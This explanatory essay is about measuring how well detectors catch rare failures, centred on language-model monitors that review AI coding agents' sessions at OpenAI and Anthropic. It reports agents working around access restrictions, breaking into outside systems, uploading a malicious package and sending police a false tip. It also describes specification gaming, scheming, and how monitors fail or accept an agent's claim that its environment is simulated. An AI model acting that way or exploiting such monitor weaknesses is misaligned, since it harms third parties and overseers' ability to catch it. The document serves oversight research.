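A detector that learns to recognise the signs that an error was planted can do well in tests and still miss real errors. In interviews with Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners described fictional threats that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, appeared where no attacker would hide them.

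Fifty-one screeners rated 600 images from their airport and judged that 34% of the fictional threats looked artificial in at least one of these ways. The rate was 8% for threats projected into bags, much lower than for threats projected onto loose items in a tray. Among the bag images, threats that were hard to see looked artificial less often than those that were easy to see.

The unrealistic threats probably inflate the airport's 88% catch rate, but not by much. Even if screeners caught all of them, they would still have to catch about 82% of the realistic ones to average 88%. They might do worse with a real bomb, because an attacker would try to hide it better than random placement does.

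McAleese and colleagues looked for similar giveaways by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the planted bugs had no obvious giveaways. Larger models did better, but this doesn't show whether they detected traces of the contractors' editing or the bugs themselves.

### Planted errors of the wrong difficulty

Planted errors can also be harder or easier to find than natural ones. The bugs that contractors planted in ChatGPT's code were more severe than the natural bugs they were compared with, and harder for people to find. But the natural set left out the hardest bugs, because it contained only those that someone had caught.

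In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used harder natural errors. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times, and paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect this was because they had used much more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them. So a critic that did well on planted bugs failed on at least one kind of subtle natural bug, the kind a more capable model might leave.

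### Planted errors of the wrong kind

The most serious difference between planted and natural errors may be the mix of types. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its improvement over ChatGPT was therefore larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. This was before they added a search step that produced longer critiques.

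Similarly, in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for both Ts and Os, but when every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Letters are an extreme case, because Ts and Os share no features. In Wolfe's earlier experiment, planted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives. Becker and colleagues think that planting a varied set of weapons might help screeners find any weapon, but this needs testing.

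For written reasoning, the kind of error that is easiest to overlook may also be the most common. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people explanations of a model's moral judgements about pictured situations. Some of the explanations were sound. Others contained a planted contradiction, an invented detail or the omission of an important step. The researchers also gave the same task to six models that can read images:

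| Planted error | Caught by people | Caught by models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |

People also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Their sensitivity was therefore about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for omissions. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to find an omission they have to notice that something is missing. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

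Across all the explanations, people also flagged an error more often when the wording was cautious (50%) than when it was confident (41%). People who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation.

Each participant saw only one explanation, so nobody could get used to mostly correct output. A reviewer who reads sound explanations all day would probably do worse. If the criterion became stricter by 0.6, as in the screener example, and sensitivity stayed the same, the catch rate would fall from 69% to 46% for contradictions and from 39% to 19% for omissions. This is an extrapolation from searches of images, where the prevalence effect is well established.

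Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine explanations that the six models had written without any planted errors. Omissions were the most common problem, at roughly 56–68% depending on the model. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of GPT-5.2's judgements. A planted test set with equal numbers of each error type can therefore overstate a reviewer's ability. The people in this study caught 58% of errors in such a mix, but they would catch 45% if 80% of errors were omissions and the rest were evenly divided among the other types.

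Better instructions can help a model find omissions. When asked generally whether the reasoning contained an error, the models caught 31% of omissions. When given a list of error types, they caught 79%. In both cases they wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. Asking specifically about omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. By the formula above, sensitivity was about 0.3 with the general question, 1.6 with the list and 1.3 with the specific question. The list therefore made the models better at telling omissions from sound reasoning. Compared with the list, the specific question mostly made them more likely to flag explanations, sound or not.

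Test designers can correct for an unrealistic mix of planted errors by measuring the catch rate for each type and weighting it by how common that type is in real output. But they need enough natural errors to estimate the weights, and the method can't account for a type of error that nobody thought to plant.

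## Monitors that search AI coding agents' work for rare misconduct

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes programs and runs commands. AI companies use these agents for much of their own engineering and research, where the agents can access internal systems and sometimes the code for the safeguards meant to restrain them. A session counts as a failure if the agent does something its user or the company wouldn't want, such as working around a security restriction. Nobody can read every session, so the companies have other language models search the session records for failures.

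### What OpenAI's monitor found

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the messages, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It gives each suspicious session a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who see only these sessions and investigate them.

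The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic and processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. No real session reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately pursues its own aims.

If the monitor read 20 million sessions, then by these figures its false-alarm rate for moderate alerts was at most 0.005%, even if every alert was false. That is only five times the target Axelsson set for intrusion detection. The monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can check.

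The figures provide much less information about the catch rate, which OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet measure with confidence on real traffic. Suppose there were ten scheming sessions. If the monitor detects 90% of such sessions and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is one in ten billion. If it detects only 10%, the chance is 35%. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to think the monitor would detect scheming. OpenAI has some reason to think so, because its monitor made no mistakes in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But the company says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

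The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported on their own, but as GovAI objected, employees may notice only the obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 failures, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and employees report 15 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches every obvious failure and no subtle ones would flag all 15, even though it catches only 60% of all failures.

The monitor is still useful without a known catch rate, because one example can reveal the cause of many failures, including some that the monitor missed. In one session it flagged, an agent that had been refused access kept trying to get around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

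### Two filters in a row

A less selective monitor would give the reviewers far too much to read. Suppose 10 million sessions contain 10 serious failures. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would raise 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

A second filter that rechecks only the flagged sessions can be slower and more expensive. If it also catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, about 8 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, which one person could read in a few days. Together the two filters wrongly flag 0.1% × 1% of harmless sessions, or 1 in 100,000, far fewer than either would alone.

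That multiplication assumes that the filters make independent mistakes. The table shows what happens if they don't:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second filter added, independent mistakes | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Second filter wrongly flags half of the sessions that fooled the first | 8.1 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Second filter misses only the failure that the first also missed | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

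The main problem is false alarms that both filters share. These are likely, because two language models reading the same record may both flag an engineer's request that an agent test the company's defences. A test on randomly chosen harmless sessions wouldn't reveal the problem. The second filter could wrongly flag only 1% of all sessions, or 100,000 out of 10 million, and still wrongly flag 5,000 of the 10,000 that the first filter wrongly flagged. Its developers therefore need to test it on the first filter's false alarms. Giving it different information, such as a list of the security tests that managers have approved, might help more than using a better model.

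In this arrangement, the second filter never sees the failures that the first one misses, so it can't catch them, and it makes no difference whether it would have missed them too. Suppose instead that both filters read every session and either can raise an alert. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 9.9 of the 10 failures but raise about 110,000 false alerts. A company can use a second filter to save its reviewers work or to catch more failures, but the same arrangement won't do both.

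### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, test their monitors on *synthetic attacks*. These are records made to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. They are planted errors, so the last section's doubts about realism apply to them. According to GovAI, these two companies are the only ones known to have published anything about such monitoring, and they haven't published enough for outsiders to judge how well it works.

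GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack but not how often the later filters pass that attack on to a human reviewer. In the two-filter example, a company could truthfully report a catch rate of 90% although only 81% of failures reach a person. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a similar point, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system and not the full system.

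GovAI recommends that companies

1. report what share of their models' output they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what share of synthetic attacks the monitoring sends to human review;
3. report what share of those attacks the reviewers escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they fear.

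The share of attacks detected is the product of the first three numbers. If a company monitors 99.9% of sessions, its filters send 81% of attacks in those sessions to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 80% of those, it detects about 65% of attacks. If it monitors only half of its sessions, it detects about 32%, and better filters can't catch the attacks in the other half.

The recommended measures don't include the number of false alarms, which seems an important omission. A company could do well on the second measure by sending its reviewers far more sessions than they can read carefully. The third measure would reveal this only if the company mixed the synthetic attacks into the reviewers' ordinary queue. Reviewers who know they are looking at a test set full of attacks will probably escalate more of them, just as airport screeners find more weapons when weapons are common.

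### A benchmark in which half of the cases are failures

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared 22 language models as monitors. They collected 1,505 pairs of responses, each pair consisting of a bad and a harmless response to the same task. The bad responses fall into three groups:

- violations of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code;
- sycophancy and bias, such as adopting a wrong answer because the user insists on it;
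- specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in how the work is judged instead of doing the work.

The share of failures that the models missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and their false-alarm rates varied about as widely. Models that missed fewer failures tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed the fewest. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged harmless responses, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged many. Requiring monitors to quote evidence for each accusation led them to catch more safety violations but also to raise many more false alarms. It hardly helped them catch sycophancy, perhaps because signs of it are spread through a response, so no single passage proves it.

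Half of the benchmark's cases are failures, so false alarms look much less serious there than they would in use. On the trend line through the 22 models, a monitor that misses 20% of failures wrongly flags about 41% of harmless responses. In the benchmark, 66% of its alerts are correct. Among 10 million sessions with 10 failures, it would raise 8 correct alerts and about 4.1 million false ones.

Rates in real use are closer to the second case. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. The true rates may be higher, because these figures count only what the monitors caught.

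The benchmark probably overstates how many false alarms a careful company would face. Each model in it answers only yes or no, whereas a company can ask for a score and set a strict threshold. The monitor will then miss more misconduct. OpenAI's low alert rate shows that a monitor can raise very few alerts in practice.

Training a monitor on the commoner kinds of failure raises a different problem. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on safety violations and sycophancy, and then tested it on specification gaming, which they had left out because such examples are hard to collect. The table shows its results on specification gaming in code. Sensitivity is the measure from the last section, calculated from the two published rates:

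| Training data | Missed | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 35% | 0.4 |
| Insecure code | 86% | 6% | 0.5 |
| Sycophancy in answers to questions | 7% | 89% | 0.2 |
| All the training data | 70% | 7% | 1.0 |

The researchers conclude that training on easy failures generalises poorly to specification gaming, and the rise in misses from 49% to 70% supports this. But the sensitivity figures suggest that training on all the data also made the monitor better at telling gaming from honest work. It missed more because it flagged much less of everything. If its threshold were lowered until its false-alarm rate returned to 35%, it would catch about 71% of the gaming, compared with 51% before training. This estimate assumes that the monitor's underlying scores follow bell curves, and a monitor that gives only verdicts has no threshold to lower. By contrast, the monitor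 trained on sycophancy catches nearly all the gaming because it flags nearly everything.

### Long transcripts

Most responses in that benchmark are between tens and several thousand tokens long. An agent's transcript, the full record of its session, can be far longer. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects monitoring in a simulated task where an agent reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends and then pays them. In the harmful versions, the agent breaks a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or using money the user had set aside for something else. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant searches of emails and files, and the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens.

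Seven Claude models rated each transcript from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. The researchers then calculated the *suspicion gap*, their term for the average rating of harmful transcripts minus that of harmless ones. A gap of zero means the two averages are equal, and a negative gap means the monitor rated the harmless transcripts as more suspicious on average.

According to the abstract, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher ratings than harmful ones beyond 30,000 tokens. The results section describes a milder failure, in which the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of the two shrinks to nearly zero in the longest transcripts. Either way, the ratings were of little use at that length. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess most transcripts involving one suspicious pattern of payments, apparently because it treated the question as a request for help with money laundering.

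In the proposed remedy, one model reads the whole transcript and records the relevant facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid, in a short ledger. A second model sees only the ledger and gives the rating. For most kinds of violation, this raised the gap for Sonnet 4.5 above 1.5 even in the longest transcripts. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder kinds.

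The comparison gives the ledger an advantage, though, because its instructions specified exactly what to check for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor received one general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. That instruction also said that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious in themselves, which could explain why, at any length, the monitor was poor at spotting forbidden uses of money. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing what to look for, as when Park and colleagues gave models a list of error types. A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same specific questions. The ledger also has no entries for kinds of misconduct that its designers didn't foresee.

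Another option is to check each action separately, which spares the monitor from reading a long text but lets false alarms accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, 63% of harmless sessions with 1,000 actions will contain at least one false alarm. As agents take on longer tasks, such a monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate per action to keep the reviewers' workload constant.

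### Incidents found late

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. The search missed the fourth, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts in which the models also turned out to have had access. Anthropic noticed the omitted transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the incident about seven months after it happened.

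Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, like the filters described above. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. To raise no more than 100 false alerts, the second stage would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 92,000, even though the transcripts it reviewed already had something in common with the real incidents.

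Finding all four again is encouraging, but four incidents are too few to measure a catch rate. The result also applies only to incidents of that severity. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some on US government websites. For example, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had worked around restrictions on data available only for a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

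In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and perform tasks on random webpages, and it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic made the case public on 9 October. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the agent's actions with its instructions might therefore not have flagged the session. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

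A detector may also raise no alarms because someone has switched it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap in coverage on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". This was sensible, because each newly discovered gap in coverage makes earlier periods without alarms weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

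### Testing monitors on known incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes one live monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. These behaviours are the kind of narrow, well-understood target that Sommer and Paxson recommended for intrusion detection. Blocking makes each false alarm more harmful because it stops legitimate work, but ending a test by mistake does much less harm than interrupting a customer.

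New offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, did worse. They caught two of the three incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers made a similar mistake when they passed solutions that followed consistently from a false step. Access to an agent's reasoning often helps monitors, but it can mislead them if they give more weight to the reasoning than to the evidence.

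When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If they behave the same way on real systems, their remaining failures will come with the kind of reasoning that the offline monitor accepted, so its catch rate could fall even as the models become safer. This is uncertain, because the models were right that the recreation was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results elsewhere.

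Failures are not always rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave internet access to a model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The Record reports that the institute found the problem when ordinary security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and contained the incident within an hour.

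When 21% of runs fail, even a crude monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs would be correct in about 71% of its alerts. The same monitor applied to 10 million ordinary coding sessions with 10 failures would raise about a million false alerts. Companies can therefore use much more sensitive monitors for risky tests than for everyday work. A single threshold for both would either miss too many failures in the tests or overwhelm the people who review everyday work.

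## Measuring a detector when failures are almost absent

A monitor may be excellent without its developers being able to show it. OpenAI still can't measure its monitor's catch rate on real traffic with confidence, in large part because the measurement requires failures and a reliable system produces very few.

### How many cases someone has to label

If a test set contains F failures and the detector's true catch rate is c, the measured rate has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/F). It lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. Measuring a catch rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points therefore takes

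F = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 failures

Planted errors could supply 246 failures quickly, but they would show only how well the detector catches planted errors. To get failures typical of real use, testers have to label randomly chosen cases until enough of them turn out to be failures:

| Failure rate | Cases to label for ±5 points | Cases to label for ±10 points | Time for ±5 points, at a minute per case |
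|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,460 | 620 | 41 hours |
| 1% | 24,600 | 6,200 | 410 hours |
| 0.1% | 246,000 | 62,000 | 2 working years |
| 0.01% | 2.46 million | 620,000 | 20 working years |

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for the variance of the measured catch rate, c(1 − c)/(Nπ), where c is the true catch rate, N is the number of random cases and π is the failure rate. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate therefore means that ten times as many cases are needed to measure the same catch rate equally precisely.

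Accuracy and the false-alarm rate don't have this problem. Measuring an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points takes 246 labelled cases, however rare failures are. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes few labelled cases, because nearly every case is sound. Developers can therefore know a detector's false-alarm rate precisely and have almost no idea of its catch rate.

### When an audit finds no failures

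If the failure rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn is about 3. Someone who checks n random cases and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. For example, finding no failures in 300 cases gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

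Suppose a monitor's alerts contain 50 confirmed failures, and another million sessions raised no alert. Reviewers check a random 3,000 of the unflagged sessions and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, or 1,000, could still be failures. The monitor's catch rate could therefore be as low as 50/1,050, or about 5%.

The catch rate could also be 100%, because the audit barely distinguishes a good detector from a bad one. If the monitor had caught only 20% of failures and missed 200, an audit of this size would still find none of the misses 55% of the time. To show that the catch rate is at least 50%, the reviewers would need 60,000 clean sessions, enough to rule out more than 50 misses. To show that it is at least 80%, they would need 240,000.

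The same audit is more informative about the rate of undetected failures. It gives an upper bound of about 0.1% of all sessions, though that is not very reassuring if the failures are acts of sabotage.

The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they overlook 30% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did when few baggage images contained a target, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n, and the audit is consistent with up to about 1,400 misses.

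### Limits on proving very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

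Even if a program's reliability improves predictably as testers fix bugs, reaching the required reliability means finding bugs that almost never appear. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the required level. By this estimate, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

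Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by asking how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure thus has an even chance of running another thousand without one. To establish an even chance that it will run for a billion more, we would have to test it for a billion hours without a failure.

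Good reasons to trust the program beforehand can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual ones add little. If a development method has succeeded in all nine of its previous uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is only 10/11, or 91%. Backup programs written by separate teams help less than they would if they failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as language-model verifiers do.

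Developers of AI agents have an advantage over aircraft engineers because their systems can complete tens of millions of sessions within months. But someone has to decide which sessions were failures. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it, and this seems even more true of checking an agent's long transcript. Labels for AI monitors are usually scarcer than running time, so better methods have to get more information from each label.

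### Checking suspicious cases more often

Reviewers don't have to choose cases with equal probability. In *stratified sampling*, they

1. give every case a suspicion score, from the detector or another model;
2. divide the cases into groups with similar scores;
3. label a random sample from every group, with a larger share from the groups where failures seem likely;
4. multiply the share of failures found in each group by the size of the group, and add up the results.

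Return to the million unflagged sessions, and suppose that the 10,000 with the highest scores, just below the alert threshold, include 200 failures. The table compares two ways to use 3,000 labels:

| | Random audit | Audit guided by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Checked among the 10,000 most suspicious | 30 | 1,500 |
| Checked among the other 990,000 | 2,970 | 1,500 |
| Failures found, on average, among the most suspicious | 0.6 | 30 |
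| Misses still possible among the rest if reviewers find none there | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The guided audit shows that the monitor narrowly missed roughly 130 to 270 failures in the suspicious group, so its catch rate is at most about 28%. More than half of random audits would find none of these failures. But the guided audit checks only half as many of the other 990,000 sessions as a random audit does, so its upper bound on misses there is twice as high.

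How many labels the method saves depends on how well the scores separate positive from negative cases. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Most paragraphs about wages score above 0.9, and paragraphs that score below 0.6 are very rarely about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups reduced the spread of the estimated catch rate from 0.034 to 0.014. If these figures are standard deviations, random sampling would need about six times as many labels to do as well.

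Regulation gives companies another reason to measure catch rates. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated content moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. They found in simulations that stratified sampling greatly reduces the labeling needed to estimate recall, and they tried it on part of Reddit. A poor classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as people label a random sample from every group.

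### Importance sampling and cases nobody checks

*Importance sampling* gives each case its own chance of selection, then corrects for the uneven selection by counting each failure found as one divided by that chance. A failure with a 50% chance of selection counts as two, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. Marchant and Rubinstein update these chances after each batch of labels, so reviewers don't need to know in advance where the failures are. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests.

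The correction works only if every session that might contain a failure has some chance of being labeled. Suppose the reviewers choose all 3,000 sessions they label from the 10,000 most suspicious. They will estimate about 200 misses and a catch rate of 20%, with a small margin of error. If the remaining sessions contain another 2,000 failures, the true catch rate is about 2%. Labeling more of the suspicious sessions would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate near 20%.

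A tiny chance of selection removes the bias in theory but may not help much in practice. Suppose 100 failures have ordinary scores and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, so each one found is weighted by 10,000. About 99% of audits will find none of them, giving an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others will find one, giving an estimate of 10,000. The estimates average to the correct 100, but each one is far from it.

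Reviewers can reduce this risk by using something other than the detector's own score to choose cases. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes a way to count a classifier's rare false alarms by preferring pairs of texts that a language model represents as similar. A random sample expected to contain one such error will contain none about 37% of the time. Using a different model to choose cases helps because it may pick out some that the detector scores as ordinary, although both models could miss the same errors.

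### Combining a cheap judge with expert labels

Another way to save expert time is to have a cheap judge, such as a small language model, rate every case and have experts correct it on a sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, average the following quantity over all cases:

judge's rating + (expert's rating − judge's rating) / chance of asking the expert

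The second part is zero for any answer the experts did not check. Suppose the judge calls 300 of 10,000 answers failures, a rate of 3%. Experts check 500 answers at random and find that the judge wrongly flagged six and missed one failure. The judge therefore overcounted by five in 500, or 1 percentage point, and the corrected failure rate is 2%. Even a badly biased judge does not bias this estimate, because the experts' random sample measures the judge's bias and the correction subtracts it.

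The experts should concentrate on cases where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of sending a case to the expert is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to 100%. In one test, they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, using ten votes from a larger language model in place of the expert. The method needed about 40% of the budget that expert ratings alone would have needed for the same precision.

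That test involved a common outcome, and the method helps much less with rare ones. If experts check cases at a fixed rate, the judge is useful only when its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the expert's ratings. For yes-or-no ratings, the judge's error is π(1 − c) + (1 − π)f, and the variance is π(1 − π). When failures are rare and the judge costs almost nothing, the condition becomes roughly

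f < πc

The first section gave this same condition for at least half of a detector's alarms to be real. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would be worse than no judge if experts checked its verdicts at a fixed rate. It could still help if the experts concentrated on the cases it flagged, which would contain nearly all its errors.

To do this, the experts need to know where the judge goes wrong. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar dataset to learn this from, they had the expert label the first 200 cases. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 98% of such batches would contain no failures and would therefore reveal the judge's false alarms but none of its misses.

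### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A developer could also estimate how often a model will fail without waiting for failures, then divide the number of confirmed catches by the expected number of failures to get the catch rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this kind of estimate on very small models, with one to four layers, by estimating the probability that a random input would make the model produce a particular word fragment. The true probabilities, which they found by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

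One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples mostly inputs of that kind, and corrects the estimate for this bias. The other, *activation extrapolation*, uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. In its best version, Wu and Hilton split the activity on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turned 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would produce the rare output.

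Importance sampling was more accurate, but it fails if the search can't find an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse to find an input. A search for an input that produces one particular code would find nothing, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

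Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this weakness matters even on the original test. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and so estimated a probability of zero. The earlier comparison had reduced the effect of such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

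Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many samples of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples survive each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but varied more from one output to another. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on which mistakes do more harm. An overestimate is usually safer for someone guarding against a catastrophe.

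All these results come from tiny models, single tokens and inputs made of independently chosen pieces, while real failures often involve thousands of words and several actions. The sampled internal activity may also be impossible for any input to produce. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates don't certify a model as safe.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample complete responses from a less safe version of a model, which they create by altering the model's internal activity. This version gives harmful answers to a given question much more often, so they reweight its answers to match the original model. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to misbehave. But it can badly underestimate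 the risk if the original model also gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict what would happen with many more queries. Their method relies on the fact that a query which fails to produce bad behaviour once may still do so occasionally. They call the chance that it does so on any one attempt its *elicitation probability*, p. The forecast then works as follows:

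1. Estimate p for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 produces it 1% of the time. The line then predicts about 5% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

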